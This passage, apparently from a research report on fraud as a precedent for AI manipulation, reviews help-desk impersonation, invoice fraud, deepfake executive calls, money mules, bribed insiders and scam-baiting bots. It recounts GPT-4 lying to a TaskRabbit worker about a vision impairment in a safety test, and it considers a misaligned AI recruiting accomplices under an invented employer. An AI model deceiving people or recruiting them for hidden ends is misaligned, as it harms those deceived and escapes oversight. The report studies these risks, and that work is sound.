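In a newer version of the call, the impostor rings an employee and poses as someone from the IT department. In February 2026 a man rang customer service at Odido, a Dutch telephone company, and claimed to be an IT colleague with a problem to fix. He used so much internal terminology that the employee believed him, according to the police account in Hart van Nederland's *Herken jij deze stem?* (2026). The employee typed a username and password into a copy of the company's login page, then gave him the verification code. The man ended the call by telling the employee there was nothing to worry about.

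Odido noticed one call and warned staff about a possible scam, but another call succeeded the next day, according to Hart van Nederland's *Nederlandse criminelen zaten waarschijnlijk achter megahack Odido* (2026). The employee did not check the call by hanging up and ringing the IT department on its usual number. The attackers took the records of 6.2 million customers and demanded €1 million. Odido refused to pay, and the hacking group ShinyHunters published the data, according to IamExpat's *Odido breach* (2026).

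*The call that comes from your own IT desk* (Heaton, 2026) reports Google security researchers' findings on another group, which rings employees about a "mandatory" security upgrade. The group calls their personal mobiles, which the company does not manage, and the number on the screen can match that of the real help desk. By July the group was concentrating on private equity firms, law firms and credit rating agencies. Google linked it to 18 Bitcoin addresses that held about $10.7 million, which suggests how much it may have earned but not how many of its calls failed.

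Security expertise does not reliably protect a company from deception. In August an employee of ReliaQuest, which sells security services, handed over a password (Markovic, *ShinyHunters taunts ReliaQuest after its own employee falls for social engineering attack*, 2026). ReliaQuest calls this an attempted breach and disputes the hackers' claim that they got much further. *Threat groups ramp up social-engineering attacks against healthcare sector* (Jones, 2026) describes similar phone calls to healthcare workers. In October the online fashion retailer Asos said someone had deceived an employee by posing as a trusted contact (Claims Journal, *Hackers Tricked Asos Employee to Steal Work Account Login*, 2026).

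None of these accounts shows that the caller needed AI. A voice expert found that the Odido caller's voice was human. Whittaker, who has reported on such hackers for years, writes in *How a phone call allowed a hacker to steal millions of people's personal data* (2026) that the best of them do not use AI, though it may help less skilled ones in future.

### Anyone who will comply

A romance scammer has to find a person who will fall in love with him, but an attacker who wants to enter a company can usually target anyone in a certain role, such as a help-desk agent who can reset passwords. If one agent refuses, the attacker can ring again and may reach another. Norman said an attacker "has only to be lucky once" with the 50,000 people who work on M&S's systems.

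If each call has a probability *p* of success and the calls are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* calls succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The table applies this to some invented rates.

| Share of calls that succeed | Chance of getting in with 1 call | With 20 calls | With 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 88% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 5% | 64% | 99% |
| 1% | 1% | 18% | 63% |
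| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 10% |

An attacker who makes 20 calls to a company will probably get in even if its help desk agents correctly refuse 95% of impostors. Training that halves the success rate per call from 10% to 5% is therefore not enough. The company needs a procedure that almost never fails, whoever answers the phone.

In practice, the outcome of one call affects the chances of the next. A refusal can alert the whole company and make later calls harder, but the attacker may also learn names and jargon from it that make those calls more convincing. At Odido the warning was evidently not enough, though the police have not said whether the same employee answered both calls.

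An organisation can be easy to deceive even if most of its employees are not. Shan Hanes's deceivers needed someone who could move a bank's money, and few people in Elkhart could. In a large company, hundreds of people may be able to grant the access an attacker wants, and one of them may be tired, new to the job or eager to help. Training the most trusting employee would do little good if the attacker could move on to another.

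These attacks are the clearest precedent so far for the premise that techniques for getting money from people also work for getting access. The criminals ultimately wanted money, but the help-desk agents and employees gave them only a way in, and most had no reason to think they were doing anything harmful. A pig-butchering gang may need weeks to persuade someone to part with savings, but a stranger can get a password reset in minutes because the agent loses nothing and handles such requests routinely. The precedent is therefore strong for small, routine favours and much weaker for acts that an employee would recognise as serious.

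### Business email compromise

In the slower form of business email compromise, a criminal first gets into someone's mailbox. The criminal can then read the messages for weeks and learn which suppliers the company uses, how much it owes them, who approves the payments and how those people write to one another. When a large invoice is about to fall due, the criminal sends a message that appears to come from the supplier and gives new bank details.

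The big-store gangs had to forge nearly everything the victim saw. In invoice fraud, the supplier, the goods, the debt and the amount may all be genuine, and only the account number is false. The supplier has earned the clerk's trust over years of honest business, and the criminal only has to exploit that trust once. The company may not notice until the supplier asks why it hasn't been paid.

American prosecutors described such a fraud in their case against Obinwanne Okeke, a Nigerian businessman. In April 2018 the chief financial officer of Unatrac, a British company that sold Caterpillar machinery abroad, typed his password into a fake login page. Over the next two weeks intruders entered his account at least 464 times. They posed as him to send the finance staff payment requests with false invoices attached, and they intercepted genuine messages that might have exposed them. The staff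 sent nearly $11 million overseas. Okeke pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison.

Some fraudsters impersonate a supplier without breaking into anyone's email account. Evaldas Rimasauskas, a Lithuanian, registered a company in Latvia under the same name as Quanta, an Asian hardware manufacturer that supplied Google and Facebook. Between 2013 and 2015 he used forged invoices and contracts to get the two American companies to pay more than $120 million into accounts he controlled. Their staff were used to paying Quanta large sums, so these payments did not stand out.

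Complaints to the FBI about business email compromise rose by about 16% in 2025, to 24,768, and losses rose from $2.77 billion to $3.05 billion, according to Adams and Reese's *FBI Releases 2025 Internet Crime Report*. The average loss per complaint fell from about $129,000 to $123,000. The totals include crude messages as well as carefully timed ones, so they do not show how often criminals spend weeks reading a mailbox before they send a message.

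### The Arup video call

Fraudsters have long sent emails in a chief executive's name, and they can now also imitate the executive's face and voice. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. It mentioned a confidential transaction, and the employee suspected phishing.

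The fraudsters then invited the employee to a video conference in which every other participant was fake. The supposed chief financial officer and several other colleagues looked and sounded right, and the employee's doubts went away. Hong Kong police believed that the fraudsters had downloaded videos of the real people and used AI to add false voices. The fake colleagues asked the employee for a self-introduction but otherwise hardly interacted. They gave their orders, and the meeting ended abruptly.

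The fraudsters kept in touch afterwards through messages, emails and one-to-one video calls. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) to five Hong Kong bank accounts. The fraud came to light about a week after it began, when the employee asked head office about the transaction. Hong Kong police described the case in February without naming the firm, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim.

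### Ferrari and other failed attempts

In July 2024 an executive at Ferrari received WhatsApp messages about a secret acquisition. They seemed to be from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, but came from an unfamiliar number. The fraudster then phoned and convincingly imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent. He said he was using another number because the matter was so confidential, and that the deal required a currency transaction.

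The executive noticed a slightly metallic tone in the voice. He apologised, said he needed to confirm who was calling, and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier. The caller hung up. Bloomberg, which reported the attempt, found no sign that Ferrari had lost anything.

The Arup employee and the Ferrari executive were both suspicious, but they checked in different ways. The Arup employee relied on a meeting that the fraudsters had arranged, so the new evidence came from the same people as the message, as it did in the big store. The Ferrari executive ended the fraud by asking for something that the caller did not control. The Arup fraud also ended when the employee eventually did the same by asking head office.

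Their positions may also have mattered. The Ferrari executive had talked to Vigna recently enough to have a private question ready. An employee thousands of miles from head office may never have spoken privately with the chief financial officer, and may have found it harder to challenge several senior colleagues at once.

Two other failed attempts in 2024 suggest that a convincing fake is rarely enough. Fraudsters used a cloned voice and footage from YouTube in a video meeting with a senior manager at WPP, an advertising group, but the manager was not fooled. An employee of LastPass, which makes password software, received calls, texts and a voicemail that imitated the chief executive's voice. They came through WhatsApp and were oddly urgent, so the employee ignored them and told the security team.

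Companies are more willing to discuss failed attempts than losses, so these cases provide little evidence of how often deepfakes work. The FBI nevertheless expects deepfakes to spread. In its 2025 report, it warned that criminals can use AI to write official-sounding emails in an executive's name and to request payments in a cloned voice, according to CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026).

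### What is known about controls

Researchers have measured the effects of training and login checks much better than the effects of the controls aimed most directly at these frauds. Grant Ho and colleagues (2025) sent simulated phishing emails to about 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system over eight months. Trained employees fell for the emails only about two percentage points less often than untrained ones. Phone calls differ from emails, but the result gives little reason to expect that a yearly course would have protected Odido.

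Login checks do better. Google researchers reported in 2019 that a code sent by text message stopped 96% of mass phishing attacks on Google accounts, but only 76% of attacks aimed at a particular person. None of the users who relied solely on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing. A security key is a small device that works only with the genuine website. It would probably have defeated the copied login page at Odido, where the employee could pass on a code, but it would not help if a help desk replaced the key for an impostor.

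A call-back rule requires staff to end the conversation and ring the person on a number from the organisation's own records. It should work well against nearly all the frauds described here, including deepfakes, because it does not depend on staff noticing anything wrong. Consultants and police widely recommend it, but no published trial seems to have compared losses with and without it. Most of the evidence comes from cases in which someone eventually rang the right person and the fraud collapsed.

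The rule fails if the employee rings a number given in the suspicious message, or if an attacker has already changed the records. If each call takes five minutes, a help desk with 1,000 resets a week would also spend about 83 hours a week on calls, the work of two full-time employees. Their wages would be small compared with MGM's losses, but a company that has never been attacked would pay them every week and see no benefit. After it was attacked, M&S temporarily let people work on its systems only from inside a data centre. Norman admitted that this made recovery slower than it would have been with contractors around the world.

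Measurements of how well second approvals work are equally scarce. If two people each miss 10% of forged payment requests and check independently, only 1% will get past both, but 10% will get through if the second person signs whatever the first has signed. Heartland Tri-State had a second check in name only, since senior employees approved Hanes's oversized wires. Attackers can also get around both controls by bribing an insider.

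Rules can make it less awkward for staff to check a request. The Ferrari executive apologised before questioning the man who might have been his boss, and a junior clerk might not have dared to ask. If the company requires a call-back for every change of bank details, even one requested by the chief executive, the clerk can make the call without seeming to accuse anyone.

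## Recruiting accomplices: money mules and bribed insiders

A call-back rule can stop a stranger impersonating an employee, but not a real employee who has agreed to help. Criminals also need helpers outside the companies they rob. The most common is the money mule, a person whose bank account or identity criminals use to move stolen money, with or without their knowledge.

### What accomplices know

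Maria Exposto, an Australian grandmother, seems to have carried drugs without knowing it. In 2014 she flew to Shanghai to meet a man she had fallen in love with online, who claimed to be an American soldier. He never appeared, but someone else gave her a bag to carry. Customs officers in Kuala Lumpur found more than a kilogram of methamphetamine in it. Judges disagreed about what she had known. The trial judge believed that she had been unaware of the drugs, but an appeal court sentenced her to death, and Malaysia's highest court freed her in 2019.

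Other accomplices have good reason to be suspicious but avoid finding out. Glenda Seim, an elderly woman in Missouri, fell in love online with a man who said he was an American working in Nigeria. She sent him her own money, then moved other people's money for him. She continued after banks and police warned her that it was fraud. She pleaded guilty in 2021 and received probation.

Some money mules work for pay. In another Missouri case, prosecutors charged three men over a technical support scam. One allegedly recruited college students to collect money from victims around the country and to fraudulently open bank accounts, while the other two allegedly instructed and paid the couriers. The men put about $7 million into a single account in just over three years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Law Enforcement Takes Action Against More Than 3,000 Money Mules*.

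Some accomplices are coerced, including trafficked workers in scam compounds. One of these workers, Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, posed as "Ella" under guard. A money mule who began willingly can also be coerced, since recruiters often threaten violence against those who try to stop, according to Police Professional's *Rise in the number of middle-aged money mules*.

### How recruiters find mules

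In October 2026 Latvian police detained a man born in 1959 who had collected cash from fraud victims and carried some of it abroad. He said a foreign company had offered him a job and that he had never met his employer, who sent instructions by phone or messaging app (Daily Baltic's *Police arrest 11 suspected money mules and couriers in October* (2026)). He may have believed the job was legitimate, though any suspect would have a reason to give that account.

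*Fraudscape 2026* (2026), by the British fraud prevention service Cifas, lists job offers among the lures used to recruit money mules. Criminals also offer "business opportunities" or overpay people who sell things online, presumably so that the seller will send the excess on to someone else. Many American mules start as victims of romance or lottery scams. A romance victim who has run out of money can still be useful to the fraudster because she has a bank account.

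Few mules go to court. In the 2024 American campaign, agencies sent about 2,970 warning letters and charged just over 20 people. In 2021 they had targeted 4,757 people and charged more than 30, according to CyberScoop. Prosecutors may believe most mules did not know what they were doing, or may be unable to prove they did. In a 2023 operation, police in 26 countries worked with Europol and identified 10,759 mules and 474 recruiters, or about 23 mules per recruiter. They arrested 1,013 people, according to *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules*, a statement from the European Banking Federation.

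In Britain, Cifas members recorded more than 13,000 mule cases in the first half of 2026, 69% more than a year earlier, according to Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026). The 69% figure probably overstates the growth. It implies about 7,700 cases in the first half of 2025, and the total for that year was about 22,000, so about 14,300 came in the second half. On those figures, cases fell slightly between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Cifas had also introduced a new category for reporting mules, which may explain much of the jump during 2025.

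People under 30 accounted for 57% of the 2026 cases, and people under 21 for 17%. Some mules may not realise they are breaking the law. Cifas found that 22% of British adults thought money muling was legal, according to FF News' *New Research Reveals 65% of UK Money Mules Are Under 30*. But recruiters also want older people, who can get credit more easily, and people without criminal records, whose payments attract less attention.

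### Are mules the bottleneck?

Florêncio and Herley (2011) argued in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* that the shortage of mules limits how many bank accounts thieves can empty, even though stolen passwords are plentiful.

An American rule limits a customer's loss to $50 when a thief makes an electronic transfer from her account, and most banks refund everything. If anyone with a password could make a transfer that nobody could trace or reverse, a dishonest customer could send her own money to a secret account, report a theft and collect the refund. Banks could not afford to offer refunds if this were possible, so they must be able to reverse transfers that need only a password.

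A thief with access to someone else's bank account needs a mule to turn a reversible payment into an irreversible one. In Florêncio and Herley's example, he sends $9,000 from the stolen account to a mule who thinks she is working for a foreign firm. She keeps $900 as commission and sends him $8,100 through a service such as Western Union. Then the bank discovers the theft and takes back the $9,000 from her account.

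| | Before the bank discovers the theft | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Account holder | −$9,000 | $0 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

The thief has really robbed the mule. He used the stolen password only to make her job look genuine and to put money in her account long enough for her to send it on. If she cannot repay the money, a bank bears the loss.

Thieves usually need a new mule for each theft. Brian Krebs, a journalist who said he had interviewed more than 150 mules, reported that most handled only one transfer. One network of infected computers collected 8,310 banking passwords in ten days. At that rate it would collect about 303,000 a year, and using them all would require roughly as many new mules. The technology company Cisco estimated that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen credentials for every available mule.

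Florêncio and Herley also point out that criminals offered stolen credentials for 5% or less of the money in the accounts, which suggests that emptying an account is much harder than getting into it. This evidence is weaker than the argument about refunds because, as they say, nobody had seen any of these sales and many of the offers may have been fake. Cisco's ratio is also only an upper estimate. But the refund argument does not depend on either figure, and banks do reverse many fraudulent transfers. Krebs described five thefts from small organisations in which banks blocked or recovered about $4 million of the $5 million taken.

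If mules are the bottleneck, making passwords harder to steal might not reduce the amount of money stolen, because thieves already have more passwords than they can use. Warning potential mules could do more. But Florêncio and Herley accept that banks' fraud detection may be another bottleneck.

### The cryptocurrency test

Florêncio and Herley limited their claim to the bank accounts of American consumers. Cryptocurrency payments are irreversible, and a thief can receive them without opening a bank account. A victim who is persuaded to buy cryptocurrency and send it to the thief, as Shan Hanes was, makes the irreversible transfer that a mule would otherwise make.

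In a case reported in December 2026, American prosecutors charged a 21-year-old man with leading a group that took more than $6 million from over 50 customers of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. The group allegedly posed as Coinbase's support staff, then laundered the money through a series of cryptocurrency transactions and divided it among themselves. InternetUA's *У США заарештували шахрая, який викрав понад $6 млн у клієнтів Coinbase* (2026) does not mention mules.

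Criminals still recruit mules, though. A gang that Spanish police broke up in 2026 had taken €140 million through investment scams and business email compromise, using at least 800 bank accounts and 67 mules, according to SC Media's *Spanish police dismantle €140 million investment fraud and BEC cybercrime ring* (2026). A company that thinks it is paying a supplier will usually send the money to a bank account, so the scammers need someone to provide one. These accounts are scarce enough that Satyam and colleagues model them as a limited stock that scammers must pay to replace.

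The need to recruit mules still limits theft by bank transfer, but it is much less of an obstacle when victims can be persuaded to pay in cryptocurrency. Cryptocurrency investment fraud made up about a third of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025. Thieves may still need help converting cryptocurrency into money they can spend in shops, but they can do that later and in bulk. *Cryptocurrency Fraud Infrastructure Dismantled* (Riehle, 2026) reports that one laundering network, which police dismantled in late 2025, had processed more than €700 million.

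### The bribed support agents at Coinbase

On 11 May 2025 Coinbase received an email from someone who claimed to have its customers' data and demanded money to keep quiet. Coinbase (2025) told investors that the sender had apparently paid support workers outside the United States to copy the data from systems they used in their jobs. The workers could see names, addresses, account balances and images of identity documents, which would help a caller pass as a Coinbase employee. They could not reach customers' money or passwords.

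Some of the workers were in Indore, India, at a contractor called TaskUs, where support staff earned $500 to $700 a month, according to *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* (Weiss and Roberts, 2025). A lawsuit on behalf of customers, described in *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025), alleges that the bribes were $200 for each photograph of an account, so three photographs would have paid about a month's wages. The lawsuit also alleges that one employee took as many as 200 photographs in a day, and that she and an accomplice recruited colleagues between September 2024 and January 2025.

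The lawyers who brought the suit have an interest in making the conspiracy look large. At the alleged rate, 200 photographs would have cost the hackers $40,000 in one day, so they may not have paid for every picture. TaskUs, which has the opposite interest, says it found only two employees who stole data. But it laid off 226 people in Indore. According to the complaint, it did so because it could not identify everyone involved.

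The employees presumably knew that selling customers' data was wrong, but they may not have known how the buyers would use it. A person who claimed to be one of the hackers told Weiss and Roberts that his team only bribed the agents and collected the data. He said other people then called the customers, and the groups split the proceeds.

Coinbase's security monitoring detected the workers looking at accounts without a business reason, and the company fired them months before the email arrived. By then they had exposed the data of more than 69,000 customers. Coinbase refused to pay the $20 million demanded and offered the same amount as a reward for information. It estimated the cost at $180 million to $400 million, including refunds to customers who had been deceived. In December 2025 its chief executive said police in India had arrested a former support agent, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase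 Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

Nobody knows how many employees would accept such an offer. In a survey Cifas reported in 2026, 13% of workers said they had sold company logins or knew someone who had. Cifas described them all as workers who "admit to selling company logins", but the share who had sold a login themselves could be far smaller.

### Hosting laptops for North Korean workers

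North Korea earns money by getting its IT workers hired for remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. An American employer usually sends a new worker a laptop, so the worker needs somebody in the United States to receive it. That person plugs it in and installs software that lets the worker control it from abroad, so the worker seems to the employer to be logging in from an American home.

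In March 2020 a stranger contacted Christina Chapman on LinkedIn and asked her to be the American face of a business that placed foreign IT workers. From October 2020 to October 2023 she hosted laptops in her home, each labelled with the company and identity it was linked to. She also shipped 49 devices abroad and passed on wages. According to the Justice Department, the scheme used 68 stolen identities, deceived 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million.

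Chapman knew that some of the paperwork was false. In one message, she asked the workers to find someone else to complete their employment forms, because she could go to federal prison for falsifying them. It is less clear when she understood that they were North Korean. Federal agents searched her home in October 2023 and seized more than 90 laptops. She pleaded guilty, and in July 2025 a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison and ordered her to pay $176,850. If that sum is close to what she earned, she received about 1% of the proceeds.

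Other hosts were paid even less. Three American men pleaded guilty in November 2025 to lending their identities to workers they knew were abroad and hosting laptops for them between 2019 and 2022. One of them, Alexander Travis, was a serving soldier and earned at least $51,397. The other two earned about $3,450 and $4,500. Travis and one of the others also took drug tests in the workers' place, which had to be done in person.

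### AI agents that hire people

Language model agents have also recruited people, but in the best-known cases humans gave the agents their aims. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a safety organisation, tested whether the model could get a person to help it. The researchers set the task, and one of them operated the web browser while the model asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model made up a lie, saying that it had a vision impairment.

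In 2025 the non-profit Sage told a group of AI agents to write a story and share it with 100 people in person. The agents advertised an event and found a volunteer to host it, and 23 people came to a San Francisco park. In 2026 Andon Labs put an agent called Luna in charge of a San Francisco shop and told it to make a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and chose staff.

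These cases show that an agent can find people for harmless tasks, but they don't test whether people would do something risky or illegal for an agent. The volunteers and staff could also hold the humans behind the agents responsible, whereas a misaligned AI would probably have to invent an employer, as the Latvian courier's recruiters apparently did.

### Help without shared beliefs

The people who recruited mules, support agents and laptop hosts only had to give them a reason to do a particular task, such as a wage, a romance or a threat. They did not have to change what their recruits believed, which a political movement or cult may spend years doing. Chapman, for example, could keep North Korean workers' laptops running without sympathising with North Korea.

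The tasks were also small and looked fairly ordinary. Someone who forwards a payment or plugs in a laptop may see very little of the crime. The help-desk calls were a precedent for gaining access, and these cases are also a precedent for getting people to run errands, including physical ones that an AI could not do itself. But bribes and wages cost money, so an AI without funds would have to rely on false promises, affection or fear.

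Recruits with no loyalty to the cause can also be unreliable. They may demand more money, keep incriminating records or testify against the people who hired them. Criminals can limit this risk by telling recruits little, but then the recruits can't use much initiative.

How long recruits last seems to depend partly on how soon someone notices a loss. Most of the mules Krebs described handled one transfer, because banks soon noticed the missing money. The agents at TaskUs allegedly worked for the hackers for about four months, and Chapman hosted laptops for three years. Her clients' employers were paying for work and often receiving it, so they had less reason to suspect anything. Court cases leave out accomplices who haven't been caught, some of whom may have lasted longer.

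## Scam-baiting bots: machines that keep fraudsters talking

Scam-baiting means keeping a fraudster talking by pretending to be a victim. A scam-baiter can ask where to send the money, which can help banks identify and close the mule accounts criminals are using. The practice began as a kind of vigilante hobby, meant to waste time that scammers could otherwise spend on real victims. *Active Countermeasures for Email Fraud* (2022) notes that the exchanges generally end in angry abuse once the scammer understands what is going on.

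Researchers and companies now use bots to keep scammers talking, and their results are evidence on whether a machine could carry out a con artist's routine. The bot has to keep up a false identity with someone who deceives people for a living and has good reason to watch for fakes.

### Lenny

Lenny, the best-known early bot, is a set of 16 recordings of a man imitating a friendly, rambling old man. The software plays the next recording when the caller has been silent for about a second and a half, and after the last one it loops back to the fifth. It has no speech recognition, so Lenny's answers are the same whatever the caller says. People who receive an unwanted call can transfer it to Lenny's number.

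*Using chatbots against voice spam* (Sahin, Relieu and Francillon, 2017) analysed transcripts of 200 of these calls. The callers stayed for 10 minutes and 13 seconds on average and heard 27 of Lenny's turns, so the recordings had usually begun to repeat. The caller said he was talking to a recording or an automated system in only 11 calls (about 5%). Seven callers thought Lenny had dementia or tried to reach his nurse. According to the security company Kaspersky, one woman talked for more than 40 minutes before she began to realise that Lenny was a recording.

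These figures overstate Lenny's performance because the owner of the server chose which calls to publish and evidently preferred long ones. In the full log of 19,402 calls, 78% lasted less than two minutes, though many of those were failed transfers or calls that no human joined. The other 4,094 averaged 5.6 minutes. The operator told Vice's *The Story of Lenny, the Internet's Favorite Telemarketing Troll* that only 1% to 2% of calls lasted more than ten minutes. Only 59 of the 200 transcribed calls were scams, and most of the rest were telemarketing. The scammers gave up sooner than the other callers, and 89% of them hung up without saying goodbye.

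Lenny works because sales callers follow a script and ask questions that invite a "yes". In the first recordings, Lenny greets the caller, complains that he can't hear well, and then says "yes" twice, the second time with enthusiasm. These replies fit almost any opening. His hesitations and elderly voice also give the caller an innocent explanation for answers that make no sense. Sahin and colleagues conclude that callers do much to keep the conversation going by reading a meaning into each recording.

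Lenny did not waste much of call centres' time. The longer calls added up to about 385 hours in 18 months, worth roughly $3,500 to $4,600 at the 15 to 20 cents a minute that overseas call centres charged. Two callers who had realised Lenny was a recording said they were still getting paid for the call.

### Language models in the victim's role

A language model can respond to what the fraudster wrote. Bajaj and Edwards (2023), in *Automatic Scam-Baiting Using ChatGPT*, ran two ChatGPT baiters for a month and heard back from more than 250 email fraudsters. The ChatGPT baiters got more replies and longer conversations than the control.

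*Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) describes a larger system, which wrote to 2,638 email addresses used by scammers over five months. Scammers replied from 1,285 of them, and about half of the rest had already stopped working. In 466 cases the scammer revealed a mule account, which is 18% of all the addresses and about a third of those that replied (the paper reports 32%, but its counts give 36%). This took an average of ten turns and a week.

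Staff looked at every message before it went out. For the first 120 days they sent the model's messages unchanged, and for the last 34 days they could edit them. The share of scammers who revealed an account was almost the same, 17.8% without editing and 17.3% with it, so the system did not need editing to work. Disclosures came faster with editing, after 3.8 days instead of 8.9, but part of the difference may be because a 34-day period leaves little time for slow cases.

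*Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes CHATTERBOX, the system closest to a long con, which was built to engage pig-butchering scammers. The researchers invented 37 people with jobs, families, hobbies and computer-generated selfies, gave them accounts on Truth Social and Bluesky, and waited for scammers to get in touch. In seven weeks, 4,725 accounts made contact, and the system talked to 568 of them. Conversations of at least ten turns averaged 44 messages over 7.8 days, and the longest ran to 487 messages.

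Making the bot believable took a good deal of engineering. Early versions said "good morning" in the evening and ignored gaps of several days, until the researchers attached the local time to every message. They also had to replace OpenAI's models and Llama 3, which often refused to play along or wrote stiff, wordy replies, and some scammers asked whether they were talking to an AI. The replacements, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, did better and cost about $2 a day to run.

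Most of the scammers tested the bot at some point, for example by asking "are you a real person?" In 20% of conversations they asked for a selfie, and on WhatsApp the system could usually send one. Some wrote "alaye", a word Nigerian scammers use to recognise one another and avoid wasting time. The bot replied that it didn't know the word, as a real victim would.

Few of these conversations reached the point of payment. Scammers gave a cryptocurrency address in 2.9% of them and a Cash App account in 3.7%. The addresses typically appeared after about 74 messages, and most conversations had ended by then. The transcripts also support the view that scammers running long frauds first get the victim to like them and apply pressure later. A language model that classified the conversations found friendly rapport-building in 96% and scarcity or urgency in only 7%.

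Other systems target narrower groups. In *The Imitation Game*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a bot approach 53 Telegram accounts that offered paid sexual video chats, a trade that criminals often use for blackmail. Thirty chatted normally and named a payment method, eight broke off early and the rest never answered. *Anansi* (2026) describes a bot that talks to fake recruiters and keeps playing the same invented victim even when one scammer hands the conversation to another.

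Companies have built such bots for telephone calls too. The British phone company O2 introduced Daisy, an AI "grandmother", in November 2024 and said it had kept fraudsters on the line for up to 40 minutes. That is a best case, like Lenny's most popular recordings. Apate, which grew out of Macquarie University in Sydney, runs bots that talk to scammers by phone and message. Neither company seems to have published both an average call length and how often scammers caught on.

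### How often the fraudster notices

| Study | Whom the bot talked to | Conversations | Length | Revealed a way to pay | Found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sahin and colleagues | Telemarketers, fundraisers and phone scammers | 200 selected calls | 10 minutes on average | Not the aim | 5% said so |
| Siadati and colleagues | Email scammers | 2,638 approached, 1,285 replied | 13 messages over 11 days on average, among those who replied | 18% of those approached | No figure |
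| Spokoyny and colleagues | Scammers on social media | 568 accounts | 44 messages over 8 days on average, short ones excluded | 2.9% (cryptocurrency), 3.7% (Cash App) | No figure |
| Yao and colleagues | Sellers of video chats | 53 approached, 38 replied | 3 rounds (median) | 57% of those approached | At most 15%, if all who broke off had noticed |

The last column matters most for AI manipulation, but its evidence is the weakest. A scammer who suspects a bot has no reason to say so and can simply stop writing, as he would if he was bored, had lost his account or thought the victim was poor. So the 5% for Lenny is a minimum, and a long conversation is better evidence that the bot passed as human than the absence of an accusation.

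People also helped run all three language-model systems in the table. In CHATTERBOX, they approved the first ten exchanges with each scammer, checked again after every ten further messages from the scammer, and confirmed each selfie and each move to WhatsApp. So none of these studies shows a model deceiving anyone for weeks entirely on its own. But the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are probably harder to spot.

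### A game between scammers and bots

If bots became common, scammers would presumably adapt. Satyam and colleagues model this as a game in which the scammer doesn't know whether he is talking to a bot or a real victim. In their basic case, 30% of his contacts are bots, so he starts each conversation 70% sure that he is talking to a victim.

Every exchange then gives him a signal, which is green if the other person seems genuine, yellow if the behaviour is ambiguous and red if it is suspicious. He revises his belief by Bayes' rule, where *p* is his belief so far that the victim is real:

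New belief = P(signal | victim) × *p* / [P(signal | victim) × *p* + P(signal | bot) × (1 − *p*)]

| Signal | Chance from a real victim | Chance from a bot | New belief, starting from 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 70% | 20% | 89% |
| Yellow | 25% | 50% | 54% |
| Red | 5% | 30% | 28% |

Two red signals in a row would bring him down to about 6%.

The scammer first builds trust, then tells his story, asks for money and finally discloses where to send it. The more certain he is, the more likely he is to move on to the next stage. At a belief of 70%, he has an 82% chance of going from building trust to telling his story, compared with 35% at a belief of 28%. He can also give up at any time, for a small penalty. Asking directly for account details at the last stage raises the bot's chance of getting them from 30% to 85%, but it also raises the chance of a red signal from 30% to about 52%.

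The scammer loses 5 points for each turn he spends on a bot and gains 100 when a real victim pays him. A computer program works out each side's best strategy against the other's, then plays out 2,000 conversations.

Both sides also have a limited supply of accounts. The scammer begins a campaign with 50 mule accounts and loses one whenever a bot gets its details. The defender begins with 1,000 email identities and loses one whenever the scammer recognises the bot and the conversation breaks down. The scammer ran out first in all 16 simulated campaigns, which is not surprising given these starting numbers.

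When 30% of the scammer's contacts are bots, he gains about 53 points from the average real victim and loses about 32 on the average bot. If those averages stayed the same, he would break even at 62% bots. In the simulation he breaks even a little earlier, between 55% and 60%, probably because a more suspicious scammer also makes slower progress with real victims.

The bots collect the most account details when they make up about 45% of contacts. Beyond that, scammers give up so quickly that adding more bots yields fewer details. The real victims a scammer still reaches are hardly safer, since about half of them pay until bots become very common.

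A share of 55% is more plausible than it sounds because it applies only to those in conversation with the scammer, not to everyone he writes to. If he sends a million messages and 1,000 real people answer, 1,400 answers from bots would be enough. Bots would also spoil the screening that Herley described, because they can answer absurd messages too.

### What the model assumes

Satyam and colleagues say that the thresholds depend on the numbers they chose and are not forecasts. They fitted two of the costs to Siadati and colleagues' results but picked the signal probabilities themselves. They also assume that scammers know the true share of bots, act independently and never replace a lost account. Real gangs share what they learn and recruit new mules, so they could probably survive more bots than the scammers in the model.

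Cheap machine labour would also help the scammer. When the simulated scammer's cost per turn fell to an eighth, his profit per conversation rose from about 29 points to 40. When he spread his messages over eight times as many people while the number of bots stayed the same, his profit per conversation nearly doubled, and he held almost four times as many conversations before his accounts ran out.

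The paper's most hopeful claim is that the defender gains if bots get better at imitating victims at the same pace as scammers get better at detecting bots. But on the path that the paper calls "equal pace", imitation is always ahead of detection. On a scale from 0 to 1, imitation ends at 0.75 and detection at 0.5. The bots' success on this path is therefore weak evidence about how they would do in an even race.

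### From fraudsters to everyone else

Gressel and colleagues separate the question of whether a language model in a long fraud can pass as human throughout the relationship without contradicting itself from the question of whether it can win the kind of trust that a fraudster exploits.

The baiting systems provide fairly good evidence on the first. With some human supervision, models kept up invented identities for days or weeks, across two apps, with scammers who were asking whether they were real. Most people are less suspicious than a scammer who knows about baiters, so it should be easier to pass as human with them, at least at first. But a friend or lover would ask for more than a scammer does, such as a video call, which CHATTERBOX could not make.

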